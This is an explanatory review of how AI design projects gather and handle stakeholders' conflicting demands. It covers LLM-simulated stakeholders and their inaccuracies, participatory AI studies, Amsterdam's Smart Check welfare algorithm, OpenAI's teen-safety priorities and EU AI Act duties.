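Han and Martelaro counted the changes students made after the activity and asked them to rate their own thinking from 1 to 7. The table shows the average per student.

| Measure | Unaided reflection | Written steps | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
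| Reconsidered what makes a design effective | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students who read the written steps without using any AI edited three times as many ideas as those who reflected unaided (p = 0.031) and reported reconsidering more (p = 0.048). Both differences were large, at more than 0.9 standard deviations. But the steps seem to have discouraged new ideas, since these students added fewer than half as many as the reflection group (p = 0.008). One student said it would take a day or two to work out what the tensions were.

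The agent group also edited more than the reflection group (p = 0.002) and reconsidered more (p = 0.030). It was the only group to report significantly more change in its thinking than the reflection group (p = 0.003). Five of its students rewrote a total of six ideas, while the steps group rewrote one and the reflection group none. For example, one student had planned for software to merge duplicate reports automatically. The agent objected that residents might feel the city didn't value their efforts, so the student decided to add each person's name to the existing report.

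Han and Martelaro report no significant difference on any measure between students who used the agent and students who used the written steps, and the two groups had identical average scores for reconsideration. According to the abstract, the agent group generated and discarded more ideas, but the difference in new ideas wasn't significant (p = 0.346), and the agent group deleted four ideas while the steps group deleted three. The 1.2-point gap on changed thinking is large enough to justify a bigger study. For now, a team without the agent could get much of the benefit from a page of instructions.

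These measures cover only what designers thought and did. Nobody tested whether the new designs served residents better, and no resident, city employee or community group checked the objections. Design students in pilot tests rated the agent's objections as reasonable. One student in the main study found some of them stereotypical but guessed, without having met the people concerned, that "there will definitely be people like this".

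Han and Martelaro suggest that the agent can serve as a checklist, because it raised every stakeholder topic that the reflection group thought of, most but not all of those from the steps group, and some that neither group thought of. This favours the agent, since it compares what the agent wrote with what students thought of for themselves.

The controls for steering the agent could hide conflicts too. Eleven of the 15 students used them to protect ideas from further objections. One protected a chatbot, and two protected the use of AI. Some residents may not want AI on the site at all, and a designer who has already settled on it especially needs to hear that. Several students also felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent. Han and Martelaro warn that designers might treat such testing as a substitute for asking real stakeholders.

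### Discussion with and without AI

Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation*, studied what AI adds when people work out requirements together. Their scenario was an imaginary organisation that manages room bookings by email and spreadsheet and keeps double-booking its rooms. They compared four ways of producing a requirements document:

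- Three software professionals discussed the problem and wrote the document without AI.
- Three others held their discussion on an online platform, and its AI tool wrote the document.
- A researcher gave a language model the scenario and nothing else.
- A language model wrote the document from a transcript of the discussion held without AI.

Two requirements specialists scored the four documents. The table shows their average scores on five of the seven criteria.

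| Document | Completeness | Clarity | Consistency | Traceability | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| People, then the platform's AI | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Model with the scenario only | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Model with the transcript | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the document the professionals wrote and the one a model wrote from their transcript, because both came from the same discussion. The professionals' document scored 3.5 for completeness and the model's scored 5.0. The professionals may have said more than they managed to write down, or the model may have added its own requirements, as it must have done when it had only the scenario. The model also seems to have done better with the discussion than with the scenario alone, but overall quality rose by only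 half a point, which can mean that one of the two raters gave one more point.

Salgado Neto and colleagues had only six participants and one document for each approach, so they reported averages without testing for statistical significance. If one group of three had talked more, the approaches could have ranked differently.

The study also provides little evidence about conflicts, because the raters didn't count them. The criteria included consistency and absence of ambiguity, so a tidy document that left out a disagreement could have outscored one that recorded it. None of the participants had to use the imaginary rooms. A useful follow-up would list every disagreement in the transcript and check how many appear in the model's document.

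### Language models that play stakeholders

Some systems make simulated stakeholders argue with one another. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for policymakers. Given a policy scenario, the system draws up a list of stakeholders and gives each a demographic profile and a set of values. Language models then debate in these roles. A model that objects to an argument must quote it, and if no other model answers the objection, the system treats the point as conceded. The system then reports how each proposal fares under several value systems or indicators, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

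If the simulated stakeholders don't agree, KITA AI reports the disagreement as a finding, along with the reasons for each position, whereas the Habermas Machine works towards a single statement. A report on the dementia tracker might record that the carer and the wearer still disagree about the live map after several rounds, and list the arguments that neither could answer. A company could then use that list in its interviews.

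Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe a way to test the system by rerunning past policy debates, with web searches limited to material from before the decision, but they report no results or other figures on how well it works. They also warn against treating its output as a consultation with the population. A stakeholder missing from the initial list can't enter the debate later, and in the standard version a language model may write that list. If the model omits the friend whose address appears in the location log, the final report won't show that anyone is missing.

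Disagreement between simulated stakeholders also depends heavily on how the developer sets up the debate. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), groups of three simulated stakeholders received a proposal that combined their positions. None of the groups fully agreed, because every stakeholder wanted a different change. When the researchers then put the changes into one proposal and let the stakeholders only accept or reject it, all three agreed in 78 of 82 debates (95 per cent). A developer could therefore report either lasting conflict or near-unanimity from much the same simulated stakeholders.

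The choice of model also affects how much AI evaluators disagree. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated policy debates in which seven evaluators judged three options according to assigned values, such as security or simplicity. When one model played every evaluator, they tended to favour the same option whatever their values. Using a different model for each evaluator cut the measure of this clustering from 70.9 to 46.1 per cent for a child welfare policy, and from 46.0 to 22.9 per cent for a housing policy. Sela used small models, and greater disagreement isn't necessarily more accurate. The evaluators may have differed because their developers trained them differently, in which case their disagreement isn't evidence of what families or tenants think.

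### How well simulated stakeholders match real people

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They told the models to answer as members of 16 American groups, defined by characteristics such as race, gender, age or disability. They also asked people outside a group to imitate its members, to check whether a model sounded more like the members or like an outsider's idea of them.

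One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. For each group, the researchers made 24 comparisons, using six measures on each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

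Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training text rarely identifies its author, so a passage that mentions a blind person may well come from someone sighted. They didn't test dementia, but the same problem could affect a simulated wearer. Relatives and professionals write a great deal about people with advanced dementia, who write little themselves. A model asked to speak for the wearer might therefore give a carer's view of what wearers want, which would make the conflict between wearers and carers look smaller than it is.

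The models also gave less varied answers than the groups' members did. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only about three. A company relying on such answers could miss disagreements among wearers, some of whom turned down extra independence in the German interviews.

Two remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of members of that group. Raising the randomness setting added some variety, but GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

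Newer models still reproduce group opinions inaccurately. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six models, including GPT-6-sol, the profiles of 640 invented Korean citizens and asked the models eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two positions to choose from. The average gap between the simulated and real shares of a demographic group choosing a position was 29 percentage points for GPT-6-sol and ranged from 23 to 31 points across the six models.

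The simulated citizens also often got the differences between groups wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons in which the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another. GPT-6-sol matched the direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and produced ties in the other 10. It also made simulated people within a group too alike. On the original questionnaire, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

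This study differed from Wang and colleagues' experiment in that it used policy questions with fixed answers and had no outsiders imitating a group, but it shows that flattening persists in current models. It also suggests that a company shouldn't ask simulated carers and wearers which group objects more to a live map, since the answer could easily be backwards.

Letting the simulated citizens debate didn't make them more realistic. Between 35 and 50 per cent changed position over three rounds, but this may not have been persuasion. In five of the six models, the groups' final opinions were nearly the same when Jang and colleagues had each citizen speak without seeing what the others said. The researchers also built simulated citizens from the records of 498 participants in a 2017 Korean poll on two nuclear reactors. These simulated citizens didn't reproduce the participants' initial opinions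 or how those opinions changed.

A model may contain information about a group without using it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that the internal workings of a small older model, Mistral-7B, partly reflected how American groups differ in opinion. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. By contrast, *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight mostly small models and found that those following their assigned personas most closely exaggerated differences in traits far beyond what people show. A simulation can therefore understate or inflate a conflict, and the transcript won't show which.

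Simulated people also tend to be unusually helpful. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 people practised interviewing simulated participants, and nine worried that the simulation was too easy or lacked the difficulties of a real conversation. One hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions because the answers had already "covered everything". In a real interview, a wearer may mention the lake only after several questions, or not at all.

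Defenders of these methods can point out that most of this evidence concerns how common opinions are. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that theoretical objections have limited force and that rigorous testing has to settle whether the methods work. Jang and colleagues' own tests leave open the more modest use of listing possible objections, because their simulated citizens produced reasoned and varied arguments even when their opinions didn't match the population's. Such a list can be useful without showing how many people hold each objection.

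### Letting models draft the list and people correct it

This suggests a compromise in which a model prepares the issues and people correct them. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) includes a version of this in context specification, a process for working out what an organisation needs to know about an AI system before deciding how to evaluate it. The team collects stakeholders' worries, turns them into clearly defined things to observe, and records what evidence each would need.

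Their example is a hypothetical rail operator that wants AI to rank applicants for jobs controlling rail operations. One worry is that the tool will shift liability to frontline workers, which the team classes as an "accountability" issue. The team might then check how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides.

Before the interviews, a language model could search policies, logs and job postings and suggest topics. But Holmes and colleagues say that learning about incentives, time pressure and informal workarounds usually requires talking to people, so they treat automated searches and conversations with stakeholders as complementary. A hiring policy, for example, is unlikely to show that busy recruiters read only the top few names.

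This is a sensible division of labour, but Holmes and colleagues also allow a model to stand in for stakeholders when direct contact is "constrained". Nearly every project is short of time or money, so a manager could use this exception to avoid interviews altogether. Holmes and colleagues haven't tried the process in a real organisation and say that it needs such trials.

A model's first list of stakeholders may have serious gaps. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) describes 25 attempts to have ChatGPT name the stakeholders in a space mission, which the researchers compared with a reference list of 12. ChatGPT found about seven on average, and which ones varied between attempts. Repeating the request can fill some of the gaps. If each attempt has a 5 in 12 chance of missing a particular stakeholder, three independent attempts will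 all miss it only about 7 per cent of the time. But repeating the request can't reveal stakeholders that a model always misses, and ChatGPT left out environmental factors and external systems every time, although the prompt said both could count as stakeholders. Current models may do better.

People may not correct the list thoroughly either. A carer who receives a neat page of 20 issues may tick the familiar ones and assume that the experts have thought of the rest. In the homelessness study, Kuo and colleagues avoided a similar problem by hiding the county's choice until participants had suggested their own. A tracker team could interview people first, then show them the model's list and ask what is wrong or missing. The interviewer could still read the list beforehand to prepare better questions.

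Models can also rewrite requirements that real stakeholders have stated. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), the rewritten versions got higher ratings for readability, reasoning, lack of ambiguity and alignment. This could help the wearer who struggles with forms, provided the wearer can reject a rewrite that reads well but changes the meaning.

*Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) uses models to extract arguments about energy projects from press articles, debate transcripts and social media posts. Each argument links to its source, so a reader can check whether, for example, a residents' association really made it. Ten users on nine pilot projects tried the tool and judged 75 per cent of about 200 sampled arguments relevant or useful. But the tool serves the developer's project teams, and the arguments they find useful may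 differ from those that opponents consider important. Like any software that searches public comments, it also misses people who complain only in private.

### Simulated against real objections

No study described here compares simulated and real stakeholders' objections within one AI design project. Han and Martelaro's students saw only simulated objections, and Salgado Neto and colleagues compared documents.

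The nearest evidence comes from US government regulation. Federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite comments before issuing final versions. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and asked language models for feedback on proposed rules. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback aligned with what people had written. The models tended to make broad criticisms and gave fewer specific details, citations and personal experiences than people did.

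The mismatch was also larger for some groups than for others. Most models agreed most often with government commenters (up to 68 per cent of their claims) and least often with labour unions (as little as 26 per cent). Assigning personas to the models didn't remove this skew. If the same happened in a design project, simulated objections would underrepresent employees more than officials. Still, people who comment on federal rules are unusually motivated, and a model's criticism can be valid even if nobody else made it.

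A study on the tracker could start by saving the agent's objections before anyone interviews stakeholders. Suppose the agent produces 8 objections and the interviews produce 20, with 5 appearing on both lists. About 63 per cent of the agent's objections would match ones stakeholders raised, but the agent would have found only 25 per cent of the stakeholders' objections. The researchers should also show wearers and carers the agent's other 3 objections, since people may recognise a concern they hadn't thought to mention.

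The next step would be to randomly assign design teams the real objections, the simulated ones or both. Wearers and carers would then judge the revised trackers without knowing which objections each team had received. They shouldn't be the people who were interviewed, who might prefer whichever tracker addressed their own complaints.

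## What organisations do with conflicting demands

A design team can have an excellent list of objections and still change nothing if nobody with authority over the budget and launch date acts on it. Studies of research projects, companies and public agencies suggest that organisations usually consult stakeholders late and about fairly minor matters. The people who run these consultations often know this and can explain why.

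### What is still open when people are asked

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers on designing AI with stakeholders and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, such as the wording of an explanation. Only 8 let them influence the model itself, for example by discussing which data it uses or how high a score must be before it flags somebody. The number of projects that involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose was also 8. In 68 projects, researchers gathered people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, but 57 of these did so only once.

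None of the projects let people rule out AI, but Delgado and colleagues included only papers that described the design of an AI system. If residents had persuaded a team not to use AI, there would probably have been no paper to include. The interviews are better evidence on this point. Interviewees from universities, companies and the public sector said that stakeholders could often discuss how to deploy AI, but not whether to deploy it.

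Companies also consult stakeholders late in development. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed 10 of them. The most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype tests (42 per cent) and usability tests (41 per cent), both of which require something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came in the later stages. None had worked out a system's objective with its intended users or other affected people. Management or a client usually set the objective, and only three interviewees had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

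Organisations have a sensible reason to wait for a prototype, because people make specific complaints once they have one to look at. But the tracker company may have spent a year on the live map by the time it has a bracelet to show. At that point it probably won't remove the map if wearers object, although it will still change details such as the colours.

*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviews 26 articles on participatory AI and justice, selected from 202 results in a search of computing conferences and journals. Eighteen concentrate on defining the problem, the early stage at which somebody can still say that no AI is needed. However, that count covers when participation should happen as well as when it does, and ten of the articles mainly offer theories or methods. Lupetti and colleagues conclude that justice-oriented participation is still more of an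 ambition than a practical reality. The 26 articles can't show how common early involvement is, because the reviewers were also looking for good examples to learn from. Seventeen of the articles came from the United States alone, and only one involved a research institute in the Global South.

Some of the strongest examples came from researchers who already belonged to the group they studied. One author of a study of service workers had spent two years as a barista, and one author of a study of San Diego's "smart" streetlights sat on the steering committee of a local coalition. Insiders hear complaints before any project starts, and people may trust them more. A coalition member may also find it harder to notice residents who disagree with the coalition.

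### Who gets asked

Project leads chose the stakeholders in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. In the other 6, researchers built relationships with community groups, which then helped to choose participants. Leads often relied on assumptions about people's backgrounds, and one interviewee from industry described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Only 3 projects involved community members from start to finish.

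In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent of practitioners had involved typical end users. Far fewer had involved people who are affected by a system without using it, even though many practitioners knew such people existed.

| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects this group | Practitioners who involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32 per cent | 11 per cent |

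Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. That test is weak for the general public, because 4 per cent of 130 is only about five people. The gaps in the table are stronger evidence. They are probably larger than the sample suggests, because the researchers advertised the survey as being about stakeholder involvement, and people who care about it were more likely to answer.

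The practitioners most often named developers (44 per cent), senior executives (35 per cent) and the legal team (35 per cent) as the people who decided how far to involve stakeholders. Only 9 per cent named user-experience researchers, the people most likely to have training in interviewing.

When affected people are hard to reach, teams often use stand-ins. Delgado and colleagues describe teachers who played the part of children, actors who played patients, and policymakers whom a team trusted to summarise what users would say. Some teams also put a user-experience researcher between the stakeholders and the engineers. One interviewee on such a project said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all."

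A conflict can disappear at each of these steps. Suppose a carer, speaking for the wearer, says he likes to feel safe. The researcher, who has also interviewed other carers, reports that "users want reassurance". The engineer receives a requirement that everyone seems to support, and has no reason to ask whether the wearer minds his daughter seeing the map.

### Cost, targets and unwelcome answers

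Most of the practitioners Delgado and colleagues interviewed wanted to do more to involve stakeholders. In companies, teams had to fit participation to performance targets set by senior management. University researchers needed publications, and they couldn't build long relationships with a community in a semester or keep them going after a grant ended. Public-sector projects had to deal with agencies, courts, lawyers and software contractors, and the law sometimes restricted who could take part. One interviewee who worked on social welfare pointed out that children are stakeholders but can't legally make the decisions.

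Several interviewees felt guilty about the result. One admitted the team had started with "the people we could easily contact" and left out the people it hoped to benefit. Another said that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. The same person thought full participation would require people to come to the office and make every decision, leaving them no life of their own.

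Delgado and colleagues reply that a little participation can be worse than none, because a token exercise may exploit people or replace real participation. Each view seems right in some cases. A tracker company that interviews two wearers for an hour each will learn something, and does little harm if it describes the interviews accurately. If it advertises a bracelet "designed with people with dementia", the next wearer who objects will find it harder to be heard.

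Even a team with the time and money to collect stakeholders' answers may have reasons to disregard them. Eight of Kallina and colleagues' ten interviewees saw potential conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell it. Seven saw conflicts with what managers or colleagues personally believed about the product. One interviewee, who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, said that management cared only about whether bad press would affect its numbers. The same interviewee had felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

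That is one person's account of one employer, but nearly half of the interviewees said the hard part was persuading colleagues to act on what stakeholders needed. Nearly all described themselves as mediators between colleagues and stakeholders. A mediator who expects to be overruled may drop an objection before the meeting, so nobody else will know about it.

These practices differ greatly from official advice. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including the UN and Amnesty International but no companies. Documents from 26 of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision-making power towards affected people. Only 11 per cent of the practitioners gave this kind of reason for involving stakeholders, while 58 per cent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs.

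Legal requirements motivated 28 per cent of respondents, who ranked this reason second in importance among their reasons. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest using the law to make companies involve people who don't bring in revenue. The suggestion is reasonable, but a company can meet a duty to consult by holding meetings and recording them, without acting on what people say.

### How an objection changes in the record

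Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that keeping records of meetings is part of the problem. They read 22 documents about three American public-sector systems and compared what agencies recorded with what community groups had said. Agencies need records that an auditor can check, so they count meetings and sort comments into categories. These categories fit requests to change a setting but often not demands to scrap the system. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and think it can happen even when every official acts in good faith.

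One of their cases is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores a family's risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls a hotline. In its answers to common questions, the county described community engagement as a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project. An evaluation of the process named staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions participation by the families whom the tool scores.

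In separate research, affected families had objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children. Pandey and Saxena couldn't find this objection in any of the official documents. The county's ethics review concentrated instead on how accurately the tool predicts maltreatment. Engineers can answer that question, but even if the data does predict maltreatment, that doesn't settle whether poverty should count against a family.

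The same thing could easily happen to the wearer who doesn't want his daughter to see the map. If an analyst records his objection as a need for access controls, the engineers can meet that requirement in full and still make the daughter, who bought the bracelet, the first authorised person. A simple safeguard would be to read the final requirement back to the wearer and ask whether it is still what he meant.

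Detroit police used facial recognition under a 2017 contract signed without public input or a council vote. At a council meeting in 2020, the campaigner Tawana Petty said the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. One council member explained his vote by saying victims of crime want every tool available. Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference to weigh against another. Their evidence is a radio station's report of the meeting, not the council's minutes, so it shows little about how the official record treated Petty's words.

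A later Detroit ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the city acquired new surveillance technology. It made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police could define themselves. Petty called the exception a slippery slope.

Oakland, California, has a stronger rule. By law, its city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and deciding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

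Pandey and Saxena chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and an objection that is missing from a document may still have come up in a meeting. So their reading doesn't prove that record-keeping causes organisations to ignore objections, but it gives anyone who commissions an elicitation exercise a good reason to keep people's original words, including any demand to stop.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

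Because Amsterdam gave journalists its models and documents, its attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm shows in unusual detail what happened to one such demand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) came from an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

The city started designing the algorithm, called Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious benefit applications to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. An investigation can delay money that somebody needs for rent. Officials hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and make fewer mistakes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and had it score each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

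In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, all benefit recipients or representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The table draws on the press investigation and an account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

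| What the Participation Council told the city | What happened |
|---|---|
| Variables such as year of birth could discriminate | The team removed age and some other variables |
| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate | The team took more care to show that it used the data responsibly |
| The city uses algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control | The city entered Smart Check in a public register, but told elected city councillors about it only in the month set for the pilot's start |
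| The experiment should stop | The city went ahead with a pilot |

The city acted most fully on the objection that engineers could address. It defined fairness as an equal risk of wrongful investigation for people from different groups. A model could meet that definition perfectly and still profile everyone who asks for help in order to catch a few. The Participation Council objected to this profiling and put fraud at around 3 per cent of applications.

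The city also struggled to meet its own definition. In May 2022, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team changed how much weight past cases had in the training data, and in tests this removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed the same applications. This time, Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag women and people with Dutch nationality.

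Accounts of the pilot differ on how well it worked. According to the journalists, Smart Check flagged more applicants than the old process and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The city's research platform reports that it seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. In both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, gave that as his reason for stopping the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

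The research platform credits citizens with a crucial role. They certainly changed the model, and they predicted the problem that ended it. But the city did not stop until 20 months after they advised it to. Groot Wassink acted after the pilot's results and a similar recommendation from Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the city. There is no good evidence that the project would have survived if the Participation Council had said nothing.

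Officials have a case too. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council's members were too afraid of another scandal to ever accept Smart Check. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The city also found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping Smart Check meant going back to the caseworkers' process.

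Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, replied that its members had always called the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. The city might have heard all this in 2019 if it had begun by asking recipients what was wrong with how it checked applications, but instead it asked them about an algorithm two years later.

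The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before its final vote on Smart Check. The city government said an evaluation had found that the system of advice wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and nothing in the public record connects the two. Under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city executive appoints the 6 to 12 members of a new Advisory Council. Former members of the old council can't join, so that other people get a turn.

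Under the ordinance, the executive must expressly consider any advice that arrives on time, but it doesn't have to follow the advice or explain a refusal. On Arnstein's ladder, this is still a level where people have the right to give advice but others make the decision.

### OpenAI and teenage users

Few companies publish how they rank conflicting values, but OpenAI did so for ChatGPT in September 2025. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that "some of our principles are in conflict". He defended privacy on the grounds that people tell AI increasingly personal things, and compared these conversations to talking with a doctor or lawyer.

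CADE Project's *OpenAI explains approach to privacy, freedom, and teen safety* summarises OpenAI's priorities for adults and teenagers. Adults would get broad freedom within safety limits. For users under 18, safety would come before privacy and freedom. OpenAI would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and sometimes ask for identification. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and in an emergency the company might contact parents or the authorities.

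Altman wrote that OpenAI had talked to experts and accepted that not everyone would agree. He didn't name the experts or describe any consultation with teenagers. Stating the priority openly is still useful, because critics can see which demand OpenAI ranked lower and dispute the choice.

Over the next year, OpenAI introduced parental controls, rules for how its models should treat under-18s, and age prediction. In August 2026 it launched a separate version for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company automatically moves users to it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates they are under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply it has feelings.

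ChatGPT's age checks also burden some adults. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's support pages, lists the signals used to estimate age, including the topics people discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how old their account is. The system may treat somebody as a teenager even if they have given an adult's date of birth. To reverse this, they must send a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. The report doesn't give OpenAI's error rate, but if the system mistook 1 per cent of 10 million adults for teenagers, 100,000 people would have to choose between using a restricted chatbot and handing over proof of age.

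Teenagers didn't reliably get the safety that this trade-off was meant to give them. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, and chatted for 15 minutes about harming herself. The parent got no alert. Other testers got none after 30 minutes or even an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. Some other protections worked.

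Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the group found failures in five areas. Fowler, writing as part of the group, wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes them. The examples are good evidence that the alerts can fail badly, but they don't show how often the alerts fail for real teenagers. A ban would also have drawbacks, since teenagers already use ChatGPT for schoolwork, questions about daily life and companionship, as ABC News reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

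Ranking safety above freedom and privacy doesn't settle how sensitive the alerts should be, because either choice could put teenagers at risk. More sensitive alerts would catch more emergencies, but would also tell more parents about conversations that weren't emergencies. An alert could endanger a teenager whose parent is violent. Other teenagers might stop confiding in ChatGPT, or move to a chatbot with no alerts. OpenAI could ask teenagers whom they would want it to contact, and offer a school counsellor or another trusted adult as an alternative to a parent.

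### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't give affected people a general right to a hearing before an organisation adopts an AI system. Kallina and colleagues quote a passage in the Act that promotes "stakeholders' participation" in design, but it comes from a chapter on voluntary codes of conduct.

Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to a duty. Before using most kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment has to identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and what the organisation will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. In the Act's non-binding introductory text, legislators added that organisations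 "could" involve representatives of those groups. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work, but the Act doesn't oblige them to ask what the workers think.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and welfare decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Article 27 assessment will apply from 2 December 2027.

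Older laws sometimes require more. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an organisation that has to assess a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". Dutch welfare law requires each municipality to let benefit recipients advise early on policy proposals and to give them information and support, which is why Amsterdam had a council of recipients to consult about Smart Check. The AI Act would probably also have required a fundamental rights assessment, but Amsterdam had already done a human rights assessment and went ahead with the pilot anyway.
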